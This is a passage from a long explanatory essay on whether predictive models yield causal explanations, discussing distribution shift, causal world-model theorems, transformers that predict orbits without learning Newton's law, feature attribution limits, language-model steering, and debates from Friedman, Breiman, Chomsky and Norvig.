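They also suggest why ordinary models can cope with new groups. If every group contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome in every group, then the best forecast for one group is also the best for the others. A model with enough data can learn that forecast without information about what causes what, much as weather models may learn about record heat in one place from data on warmer places.

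Reddy and colleagues suggest hidden confounders as another explanation. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relationship between income and food stamps differs too, even if income is a true cause. Other features can then improve the forecast by carrying information about the policies. In the poison example, the reading helps in the same way when something unmeasured makes patients more ill.

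To check whether such relationships do shift, Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information a person's group adds about the outcome once the features are known. Most of their estimates are around 2, but the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit. An identity links this quantity to three others they estimated, and those three estimates imply values between about 0.02 and 0.42 across the eight datasets. So the relationships probably do shift, but by much less than the reported estimates suggest. The estimates can't show that hidden confounders cause the shifts, which could also arise if states have different rules about who can get food stamps.

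Some researchers report better results with causal models. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model that used only direct causes was highly accurate for patients aged 76 and over after training on younger ones. But the rival methods for coping with new conditions included IRM, VREx and Group DRO, which all did worse than ordinary boosted trees in Reddy and colleagues' tests. According to the study, other variables may also contain information that the causes miss. In *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health*, Adibi, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that, in the experience of researchers at a 2024 symposium on health care, fully causal models are often robust but less accurate.

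Nastl and Hardt suggest looking for the benefits of causal methods where shifts are larger. One of their examples is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where patients with asthma would no longer get the intensive care that made their risk look low.

### Intensive care in nine databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested anchor regression on 400,000 patients from nine databases in North America, Europe and China. Drugs that raise blood pressure should do so in every hospital. Patients who receive them also die more often, because doctors give them to the very ill, and the strength of this correlation depends on each hospital's practices. Anchor regression should make the forecasts rely less on correlations that vary between hospitals.

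One task was to predict, a day ahead, the level of creatinine in a patient's blood, which rises when the kidneys are failing. A version of anchor regression built from decision trees cut the squared error by about 1% for several of the databases, and by about 3% for the least similar of the nine, which came from a children's hospital in China. These gains are small and depend on choosing a good γ. Choosing one in advance was hard, because testing on the more similar hospitals led to values that were too small for the least similar ones.

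Records from the new hospital can help more. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well as models trained on other hospitals' large databases. In a few other databases, the gain from anchor regression looked small as a percentage but was about the same as the gain from doubling the number of local patients.

### Correcting a forecast with a few new cases

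The poison example shows why a few local cases can be so useful. Suppose that the hospital has changed laboratories and then learns how ill n patients really were. It can work out how far its forecasts were off on average and subtract that from later forecasts. The error of the forecast from both variables becomes

0.5 + 0.5/n

With one patient this is 1, the same as using the cause alone. With four it is 0.625, however large the shift. The correction works only if the shift is steady and the true outcomes become known soon enough. Google Flu Trends roughly met both conditions, since its estimates were too high for about two years while the CDC kept publishing new figures. This helps explain why combining its estimates with the CDC figures worked so well.

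Kostin and colleagues study a related problem, in which an analyst uses a few new cases to choose between models trained elsewhere. If two models' squared errors differ by Δ, choosing reliably takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, and no method can do it with far fewer. Large shifts make the choice easy because they greatly increase the unstable models' errors. When shifts are small, using every feature risks little extra error.

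Medium shifts were the hardest in simulations of the skin cancer example. Four new cases were too few to rule out the bad models, but eight gave much better results. Causal knowledge helped by shortening the list of models to choose from. On real data about gene activity, however, invariant causal prediction rejected every set of predictors, so the researchers had to consider all 512 possible sets.

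### What an agent must know to adapt

So far "causal" has mostly meant using only causes as predictors, but someone with a causal model of the poison example would still use the reading, because they know how it arises. If they learned that the new laboratory's readings were too high by s, they would subtract s and keep the error at 0.5.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to adapt its decisions to enough different shifts in conditions must have learned a causal model. The result doesn't depend on the agent's training method or internal design.

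The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices, as the barometer can illustrate. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever the chance of a storm is above 20%, and someone tells it that the needle will be pushed to "low" every morning. An agent that knew only the correlation would carry the umbrella, but one that adapts correctly knows the chance of a storm is still 18% and leaves it at home.

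To find the exact probability the agent is using, imagine a machine that can create a storm, and tell the agent that it will do so on a random share q of days. If the chance of a storm on the other days is p, the overall chance is q + (1 − q)p. The agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches about 2.4%, so

p = (0.20 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) = 0.18

The agent switches at the same point if someone pushes the needle to "high" instead. An observer can therefore tell from the agent's choices that moving the needle has no effect on storms. With enough such tests, the observer can work out which variables affect which, and how strongly, among those that influence the agent's payoff.

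The theorem makes several demanding assumptions. The agent must choose well under every intervention in a very large set, including random mixtures of interventions, and must have information about which one applies. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is only approximate. The best decision must also change under some shifts. If carrying an umbrella were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the weather. The decision also must not affect the variables on which the agent's payoff depends. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but heating a room to keep it at 20°C changes the temperature, so the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat and doesn't contradict the finding that one can work without a model.

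The theorem is also consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results. Their models had to stay accurate under a few natural shifts, which were probably fairly mild, but didn't have to adjust to each one. A surface model can do that. The theorem also doesn't imply that forecasters should use only causes as predictors, because a causal model includes how effects arise. It implies that an agent trained only on passive records can't adapt to every such shift unless it also has the right causal assumptions, because different causal structures can produce the same records.

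*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result about varied goals rather than changing conditions. An agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, each taking several steps, must have learned to predict how its actions change its surroundings. An observer can recover those predictions from the agent's behaviour, and can do so more accurately when the agent performs better and can handle goals with more steps. But an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without learning the probabilities of different outcomes, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed.

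## Can an explanation be recovered from a fitted model?

Someone who can watch an agent adapt to enough different interventions can work out the causal model behind its choices. More often, people have only a model fitted to passive records and hope to learn from it why things happen. Sometimes the records don't contain enough information to show this, however well the model fits.

### Opposite causes, identical fit

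Suppose that X and Y jointly follow a bell curve, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that they correlate at 0.5. One analyst thinks that X causes Y:

Y = 0.5X + noise with a variance of 0.75

Another thinks that Y causes X:

X = 0.5Y + noise with a variance of 0.75

In the first model, Y has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and a correlation with X of 0.5. The second model gives the same figures. Those figures and the means determine the joint distribution, so the two models assign the same probability to every dataset. A third model, in which a hidden Z causes both X and Y, can match them too. The three models differ only in their predictions about the effects of interventions.

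| Structure | Average Y when X happens to be 2 | Average Y when someone sets X to 2 | Average X when someone sets Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z causes both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to raise Y should change X if the first model is true, and would be wasting effort if either of the others is. A million more records would not help to choose between them. (The learned weather models that "predicted" yesterday from today relied on the same fact, that a correlation can be used in either direction.)

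An experiment would settle the matter, and outside knowledge might too, such as knowing that X always happens before Y. With more variables, or noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, the data can sometimes rule out some causal structures, but only with further assumptions.

### The Rashomon effect

Fitted models can also disagree about which variables matter at all. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues describe the effect as the existence of many equally good predictive models for the same dataset, and say it occurs with many real datasets.

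For example, suppose that two variables with a variance of 1 correlate at 0.95 and have equal effects on an outcome:

Y = x₁ + x₂ + noise with a variance of 1

A model with both x₁ and x₂ accounts for 80% of the variation in Y, and a model with either one alone accounts for 78%. Each one-variable model leaves out a variable that affects Y and gives the other a coefficient of 1.95, nearly twice its true effect.

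The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess demonstrated this in 2017 with survey data on the value of American homes. They split the data into ten parts of about 5,000 homes and fitted a lasso regression to each. The lasso penalises the size of coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it appears to pick out the variables that matter. The ten regressions predicted about equally well, but they picked different variables, with few stable patterns. A house's floor area and its number of rooms carry much of the same information, so small differences between samples can decide which one the lasso keeps. A researcher with only one of the ten parts might have mistaken the variables picked there for the determinants of house prices.

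Having many good models can also be useful. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that if many different models predict well, some of them are probably simple enough for people to understand, so users need not give up accuracy to get a readable model. A readable model would help a hospital check for mistakes such as the rule about asthma and pneumonia. But a readable model isn't necessarily true. Both of the one-variable models above are easy to read, and both are wrong about what would happen if someone changed x₁.

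### Reading coefficients as effects

A regression can use the right variables for forecasting and still have coefficients that mislead about effects. In the earlier poison example, the best forecast of how ill a patient is averages the dose, x₁, and a laboratory reading that the illness raises, x₂. Including the reading improves the forecast but makes the dose's coefficient a wrong estimate of its effect. Someone who read the coefficients as effects would conclude that one more unit of poison makes a patient half a unit more ill, when the true effect is a full unit. They would also wrongly conclude that lowering the reading makes patients better.

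Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, used simulations to test when the model that predicts best also gives the best estimate of an effect. They simulated 28,800 datasets, each with a treatment, an outcome it affects, and four other variables, and fitted about 1.7 million models. To estimate the treatment's effect well, an analyst should include any confounder, meaning a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Adding a variable that affects only the outcome makes the estimate more precise, while adding one that affects only the treatment makes it less precise. Adding a variable that is affected by both the treatment and the outcome biases the estimate. Scholz and Bürkner concluded that choosing models by their predictions is a safe way to find good estimates only if the candidates are already sufficiently consistent with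 the true causal structure. An analyst therefore needs much of the explanation before predictions can help refine it.

Even the ideal model in that study gives a sound estimate of only the effect it was built to estimate. Suppose age affects both whether people take a drug and how healthy they are. A regression of health on the drug and age can correctly estimate the drug's effect, but its coefficient for age leaves out the effect age has on health by changing who takes the drug. An analyst who wants the total effect of age needs a different regression.

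### A network that predicts orbits

Perhaps a large enough network, trained on enough data, would find the true explanation because it is the most economical way to predict. Physics offers a good test, since the right answer is known. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

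In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of positions from solar systems that obey Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented forces should learn this from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly.

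Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to summarise its answers for five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula that best matched the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
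| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and in three of the five the force doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law when the researchers applied it to a simpler model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

That comparison was somewhat unfair to the network. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same proportion, so its mass cancels out of its motion:

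acceleration = F / m₁ = G m₂ / r²

The positions therefore contain very little information about a planet's own mass, and no network could have recovered the full force from them. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each noticeably moves the other, so the orbits contain information about both masses. The search then gave m₁ / eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still far from Newton's law.

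The same researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the board it produced was often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. The network had kept enough information about the board for its original task of predicting the next move.

### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

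Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to examine. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. In 50 tests under conditions outside the training range, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the fine-tuned network had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

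Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested a network that predicted supernova explosions poorly. The linear formula's estimates of the gas's energy were off by 140% on average, which correctly suggested that the network had learned little. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, probably because it taught the network to estimate the energy.

So the original network contained more physics than the fine-tuning test suggested. But Internò and colleagues recovered only an approximation to Newton's law, 1/r² plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass. Their method also shows only that someone can calculate the force from the network's activity, which doesn't establish that the network uses the force to make its forecasts. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that it may be possible to read several different descriptions of a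 system from the same network.

### Kepler's ellipses forecast better than Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account of what such networks learn. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so it had to learn from the data which labels stood for neighbouring places, and it did this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own mistakes.

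They then varied how much of the past a network could use. Newton's laws need only the last two positions. If Δt is the time between positions and M is the star's mass, then for short steps

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM r(t) / |r(t)|³) Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to its star, and |r| is its distance. With only two positions to work from, a network's internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999). With 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9, but the network encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, at 0.998. It seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

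The networks with the longer history also made better forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force. In the equation above, if each position has an independent error of size σ, then 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) has an error of √5 × σ, or about 2.2σ. An ellipse fitted to many positions averages much of the error away, so its forecasts have lower variance. Choosing between these networks by forecast accuracy would therefore have favored the one that described the orbits over the one that came closer to explaining them.

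Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. This improved its forecasts of position, even though it didn't use the angular momentum estimates to make them. But they also found that making a physical quantity easier to read from a network didn't necessarily improve its long-range forecasts.

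### Recovering Newton's law

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the correct law from data by building more physics into the model. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, they used 30 years of data on the real motions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

They began with a network that calculates an unknown interaction between each pair of bodies, adds up the interactions on each body, and divides the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. Training adjusted both the interaction and these numbers until the accelerations matched the data. Next, they applied symbolic regression to the interaction alone. The search tried more than 100 million formulas and scored them on accuracy and simplicity. The best-scoring formula had the same form as Newton's law of gravitation. Finally, they replaced the network's interaction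 with this formula and estimated the adjustable numbers again. The new estimates matched the bodies' true masses with an average error of 1.6%, down from 9.1%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

The network's design contained much of the answer. It divided the total interaction on each body by a number for that body, which is Newton's second law, F = ma. Lemos and colleagues also required the forces between each pair of bodies to be equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. They assumed that only relative positions matter, trained the network on randomly rotated copies of the data, and preferred simple formulas. They still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. That was a real discovery, and they say it was possible only because of these assumptions.

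Other symbolic regression methods make different assumptions. Some choose from a fixed list of possible terms, and others breed formulas by trial and error. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applies the program AI Feynman to the orbit of Mars. The program uses a neural network to check for properties, such as symmetry, that let it break the unknown equation into simpler ones.

Language models can now use their knowledge of physics in the search and run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests them in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one world, Claude Opus 4.7 used 16 rounds of experiments and proposed an attraction proportional to 1/r, as gravity would be in two dimensions, instead of 1/r². It identified the formula as a known solution to a standard equation of physics. Unlike the orbit network, it could intervene and draw on knowledge of what physical laws tend to look like.

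### What feature attributions measure

Few models of loans or diseases have a short formula behind them. People who want to explain such a model's forecasts often use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case in question with a baseline, such as the average case or one with every input set to zero. The shares add up to the difference in the model's output:

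sum of the shares = output for this case − average output for the baseline

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive share doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, although people commonly read it that way. Suppose that a bank's model uses only income, and gives a 20% chance of approval at the baseline income of $20,000 and a 60% chance to an applicant who earns $60,000. Income's share is then +40 points, the whole difference. But the chance of approval might peak at 70% for an income of $50,000 and be falling by $60,000, in which case a small raise would lower the applicant's chance. In another model with the same two figures, the chance might still be rising at $60,000. Income's share is +40 points in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it which model the bank uses.

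Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for any method whose shares add up in this way and which treats inputs separately when the model does. Suppose that someone uses the shares to decide whether a model has some property, such as responding to a particular input near a given case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the property when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. In the worst case,

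sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The theorem requires a class of models, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the methods work.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so the experiments matter more. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets and used the two methods to judge whether the output depended on an input and which way to change that input. The judgements were close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

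They recommend the more direct approach of changing the input, running the model again and seeing how the output changes. This works well because anyone with access to a model can intervene on it as often as they like. But it explains only the model, not the world. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that a statement like "your loan would have been approved if your income had been higher" rests on correlations in the training data. It may correctly describe the bank's model without describing what makes people repay loans. Similarly, a perfect explanation of a storm forecast based on a barometer would attribute the forecast entirely to the barometer's reading, which doesn't cause the storm.

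### Neural networks as models of human vision

Cognitive scientists face this problem when they use neural networks to explain how people see. Networks trained to classify photographs predict people's mistakes and the activity of brain cells better than earlier models did, and some researchers have called them the best models of human vision. In 2022 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that these predictions don't justify that claim, because the tests rarely vary one feature of an image while holding the others fixed. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually indicate the same category, so a network that relies mostly on texture can give the same answers as people who rely mostly on shape. Showing both a cat's outline filled with elephant skin would reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues added that the networks accounted for almost none of the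 findings from psychologists' controlled experiments.

Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan (2023) replied in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior* that the same gap between prediction and explanation appears in several other areas of behavioural research. They called it unavoidable when researchers fit large models with few theoretical commitments to limited samples of very noisy behaviour.

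That is plausible, since many models are nearly equally accurate under those conditions. But "unavoidable" applies only while the conditions hold. The cat with elephant skin is an intervention, and a few such images can distinguish two models that thousands of ordinary photographs can't. Bowers and colleagues wanted more experiments of this kind, so the two groups' arguments are largely compatible.

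### Does a partial explanation help to change a network?

A partial explanation of a network might still be useful if it showed people where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. The researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate each fact. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a 92% probability as the city of the Space Needle, but this fell to 0.1% when they scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle". They then restored the original activity a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back.

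When Hase and colleagues edited layer 6 to make the model give a false answer, their success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how strongly tracing had pointed to that layer. The correlation should be positive if facts are stored where tracing finds them. Across layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits worked very well at every layer they tried except the last, so an editor needed little knowledge of where the fact was stored.

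*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can label and then turn up or down. Another is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Prompting is a clear case of black-box causal knowledge, because the user knows that the request changes the answer without knowing how the model produces the change. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a method that takes the average difference in internal activity between texts with the concept and texts without it, and adds that difference to the model's activity.

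More recent results for sparse autoencoders are better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that they come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on the same benchmark if researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. Even features chosen by interpretation alone affected the model's output much as their labels suggested. Partial explanations can therefore guide control better than the 2025 results implied, although the method doesn't yet beat fine-tuning. Researchers still have reasons to want an alternative to prompting, since users can sometimes get around a prompt's instructions, and a prompt doesn't reveal what the model is doing with them.

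## What does a science lose if it settles for prediction?

A user can get good answers from a language model without knowing how it produces them. Some economists, statisticians and psychologists have wanted to judge scientific theories in a similar way, mainly by their predictions. Their critics think this gives up much of what science is for. But the two sides often mean different things by "prediction", and some of the dispute disappears once that is clear.

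### Friedman's test

In the 1940s economists argued about the theory that a firm produces goods until the cost of making one more equals the money it would bring in. Critics objected that few businesspeople make this calculation. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that this didn't matter, because the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions come true. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots someone could predict well by assuming that he plays as if he were solving equations about angles and speeds, even though he doesn't solve them.

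Friedman's main example is the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², which predicts that a ball will fall 64 feet in two seconds. The law holds exactly only in a vacuum, but it works well for a ball dropped from a roof. It fails for a feather, and for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, which it predicts will be falling at 800 feet per second after 25 seconds. According to Friedman, nobody can tell from the air pressure alone whether the air is thin enough to ignore. People have to find out where the formula works, and specifying this is part of the theory.

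Friedman wanted economics to predict the consequences of any change in circumstances, such as whether a minimum wage would reduce poverty. To predict the effect of an intervention like this, a theory has to get some causes right, even if it describes the mechanism wrongly, so Friedman's position is not a defence of surface models.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, defended models that make no claims about causes. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger, which he put at 98%, assumes that a particular kind of equation produced the data, estimates its coefficients and draws conclusions from them. The other 2% treat the process that produced the data as unknown and look for whatever procedure best predicts new cases.

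Breiman complained that most statisticians' conclusions are about their equation, and may be false of the world if the equation is wrong. One statistician studying a university regressed salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear equation suited the data. The usual checks might not have revealed a poor fit. When Breiman simulated data with seven predictors, standard tests didn't reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear.

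Breiman preferred methods such as the random forest, which grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. In a test on recognising letters, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and a forest only 3.4%. People can read a single tree, but hardly anyone could follow the votes of a hundred.

Breiman still wanted to understand the world, so he advised researchers to find an accurate model first and then work out why it succeeds. He thought more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism. This is only partly right. A very inaccurate model is a poor guide to how things work, but many accurate models contradict each other, as his own Rashomon effect implies.

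Theory also contributed to one of Breiman's successes. In the 1970s he worked on detecting chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. Standard methods were hard to adapt to the data, so the team studied the marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A decision tree built from these questions was 95% accurate.

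In a comment published with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box is sometimes the better choice, as in flood warnings and short-term economic forecasts. But people often want predictions for conditions very different from those in the data, such as what would happen to American cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. The statistician Robert Kass looked back on the debate 20 years later in *The Two Cultures* and still thought Breiman had mistaken one part of science for the whole.

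### Psychology

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argued that psychology has too many intricate theories with little or no proven ability to predict what people will do. Psychologists often write that a model "predicts" an outcome when they have only fitted it to a sample. Suppose a study has 50 people and 20 unrelated predictors, each correlated with the outcome at 0.1. On average, a regression will seem to account for 45% of the variation in that sample, but the same equation will account for only 2% in new people. Researchers make this worse when they try several analyses and report the one that worked.

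Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to put prediction first, partly because they expect it to lead to better explanations later. Their figures strongly support testing models on new people, but explanatory theories can be tested this way too, by repeating an experiment on a new sample. In an online discussion, *Choosing prediction over explanation in psychology*, one critic objected that the word "prediction" covers both forecasting from observed behavior and forecasting the effects of an intervention. Machine learning methods are mostly designed for the first.

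Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against the opposite mistake of building a model for prediction and then uncritically reading it as an explanation. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, treat accuracy and interpretability as complements and recommend using both to judge an explanation.

### Chomsky and Norvig on language

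The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked prediction as a standard for science at a symposium at MIT in 2011. He complained that people who build statistical models of language count approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he thought was new in the history of science. He had earlier compared observing without looking for explanatory principles to collecting butterflies.

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, disagreed with Chomsky. In 2009 he had argued with his colleagues Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less data in language tasks. He replied to Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that science has always involved both gathering facts and making theories, and that engineering success is some evidence that a model has got something right.

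Chomsky and Norvig also disagreed about what statistical models could do. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered either. He took this as an objection to statistical models of grammar. Pereira later trained a fairly simple model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical sentence a probability 200,000 times that of the reversed one. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 with a cruder model trained on books published before 1955.

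A model can predict accurately without explaining what it predicts, as one of Norvig's own examples shows. In a trillion words of English, the spelling rule "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words such as "science" and "ancient". A model based on the frequency of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but Norvig concedes that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. Such insight would require knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages the words came from.

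Language models have since settled much of the argument about performance. They learn largely by predicting the next word, and by 2026 they could write long, grammatical passages on almost any subject, so it is no longer reasonable to think that a statistical learner must miss grammar. Their success is weaker evidence about how children learn, because the largest models train on trillions of words and a child hears at most tens of millions a year.

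Better performance doesn't answer Chomsky's complaint about insight either. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is a warning that a model can predict superbly from a different description. But language models do give linguists something to experiment on. Norvig suggested that people could learn from a model with billions of parameters by studying where it fails and how its learning depends on the data. A linguist can train one on text from which every example of some construction is missing and see whether it still learns the rule. Nobody could do that to a child. (A language model can also give linguists' explanations of grammar, but it learned those from text that linguists had written.)

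### A gearbox and a new case

In *Gears vs Behavior*, John Wentworth imagines hundreds of teams competing to predict how a wheel will turn when someone turns a crank on the other side of a closed gearbox. With hundreds of thousands of measurements, the winning model is extremely accurate, but it doesn't reveal what is in the box. In a simple row of gears, the wheel's speed depends on the sizes of the first and last gears, and its direction depends on whether the number of gears is odd or even. A box with three gears can therefore behave exactly like one with five.

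Wentworth grants that not having seen inside the box may not matter if data are plentiful and nothing changes. But someone might attach a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand could, or flip a never-used switch that disconnects the gears. A person who has seen inside the box can work out what the switch will do.

Norvig makes a similar point with the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another. With n justices, the number of handshakes is

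h = n(n − 1) / 2

A table of the answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate as the formula over that range. But if Congress added a tenth justice, only the formula would give the answer, which is 45.

A model fitted to broader data could replace some of this knowledge. If the records included other gearboxes with motors, the model might predict this one correctly. In tests on real data, surface models have often stayed accurate under moderate changes. An explanation can also be too narrow. Someone who knows how the gears fit together, but not how strong their teeth are, won't foresee that the motor will strip them. Explanation has its clearest advantage when no one has records of a similar case.

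### Choosing what to change

Throwing the switch is an intervention, and Pearl (2020), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, again argues that correlations alone can't predict what an intervention will do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that babies and chimpanzees learn about causes without a scientist's theory, presumably from data they gather by observing the effects of their own and others' actions. Pearl answered that a learner also needs a built-in template for organising those data, and Bengio agreed. They therefore disagree less than Pearl's title suggests, since both accept that a learner can learn about causes from data if it has suitable starting assumptions and the data include the results of interventions.

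A predictive model that has learned from enough interventions can show where to intervene. Such a model is causal even if nobody can interpret it, and the black-box causal knowledge it gives its users is all that Friedman's test requires.

Predictive knowledge without explanation can become unwieldy. *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* gives the example of ibuprofen, which people can use for pain without knowing how it works. They would have to learn more and more separate facts if they also needed to know which pains it won't help and which other substances would have the same effect. Eventually, learning the chemistry would probably be the quickest way to cover all those facts.

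### Finding faults and choosing experiments

If the gearbox's wheel stops turning, a surface model's errors will grow. Its users can refit it so that it correctly predicts that the wheel won't move, whereas a mechanic would check the switch. Similarly, economists could refit the Phillips curve after it broke down. But according to Wentworth, Friedman and Edmund Phelps had each used a simple model of individuals' expectations to predict beforehand that the curve would fail if people came to expect inflation.

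A surface model given records of thousands of broken gearboxes might match symptoms to faults as well as the mechanic does, but it would have more trouble with a fault that nobody had recorded. Asking why a prediction failed can also lead to a better theory. Friedman notes that the more general theory of falling bodies, which covers some effects of the air, came largely from attempts to explain the simple formula's errors.

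Pearl argues that researchers need theories to choose experiments, because they have to judge what each experiment might reveal. An algorithm can do part of this work. The robot that searched for new drugs used its earlier results to choose the next reactions, but researchers had decided what it could mix and what it would measure.

An explanation can suggest measuring something new. In the 19th century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that they were slightly unfair. A table of how often each face came up is enough to predict later rolls. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes considered how someone might have made the dice. He reasoned that the last cut is the hardest to get even, so one dimension might differ from the other two, and that the hollowed-out spots would shift the centre of mass. These two faults accounted for all the bias in the white die.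 Wentworth points out that anyone who found the dice could check for the uneven dimension with calipers. A surface model fitted to the shapes and rolls of many other dice might have made the same prediction, but only if someone had already thought to record the shapes.

Even false explanations can help in this way. Cox mentions hypotheses in biology that led to important progress and later turned out to be quite false. But a theory can also narrow the search too much, as seems to have happened with the students who read half of the truth about the rolling wheel and then tried fewer arrangements.

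### Understanding for its own sake

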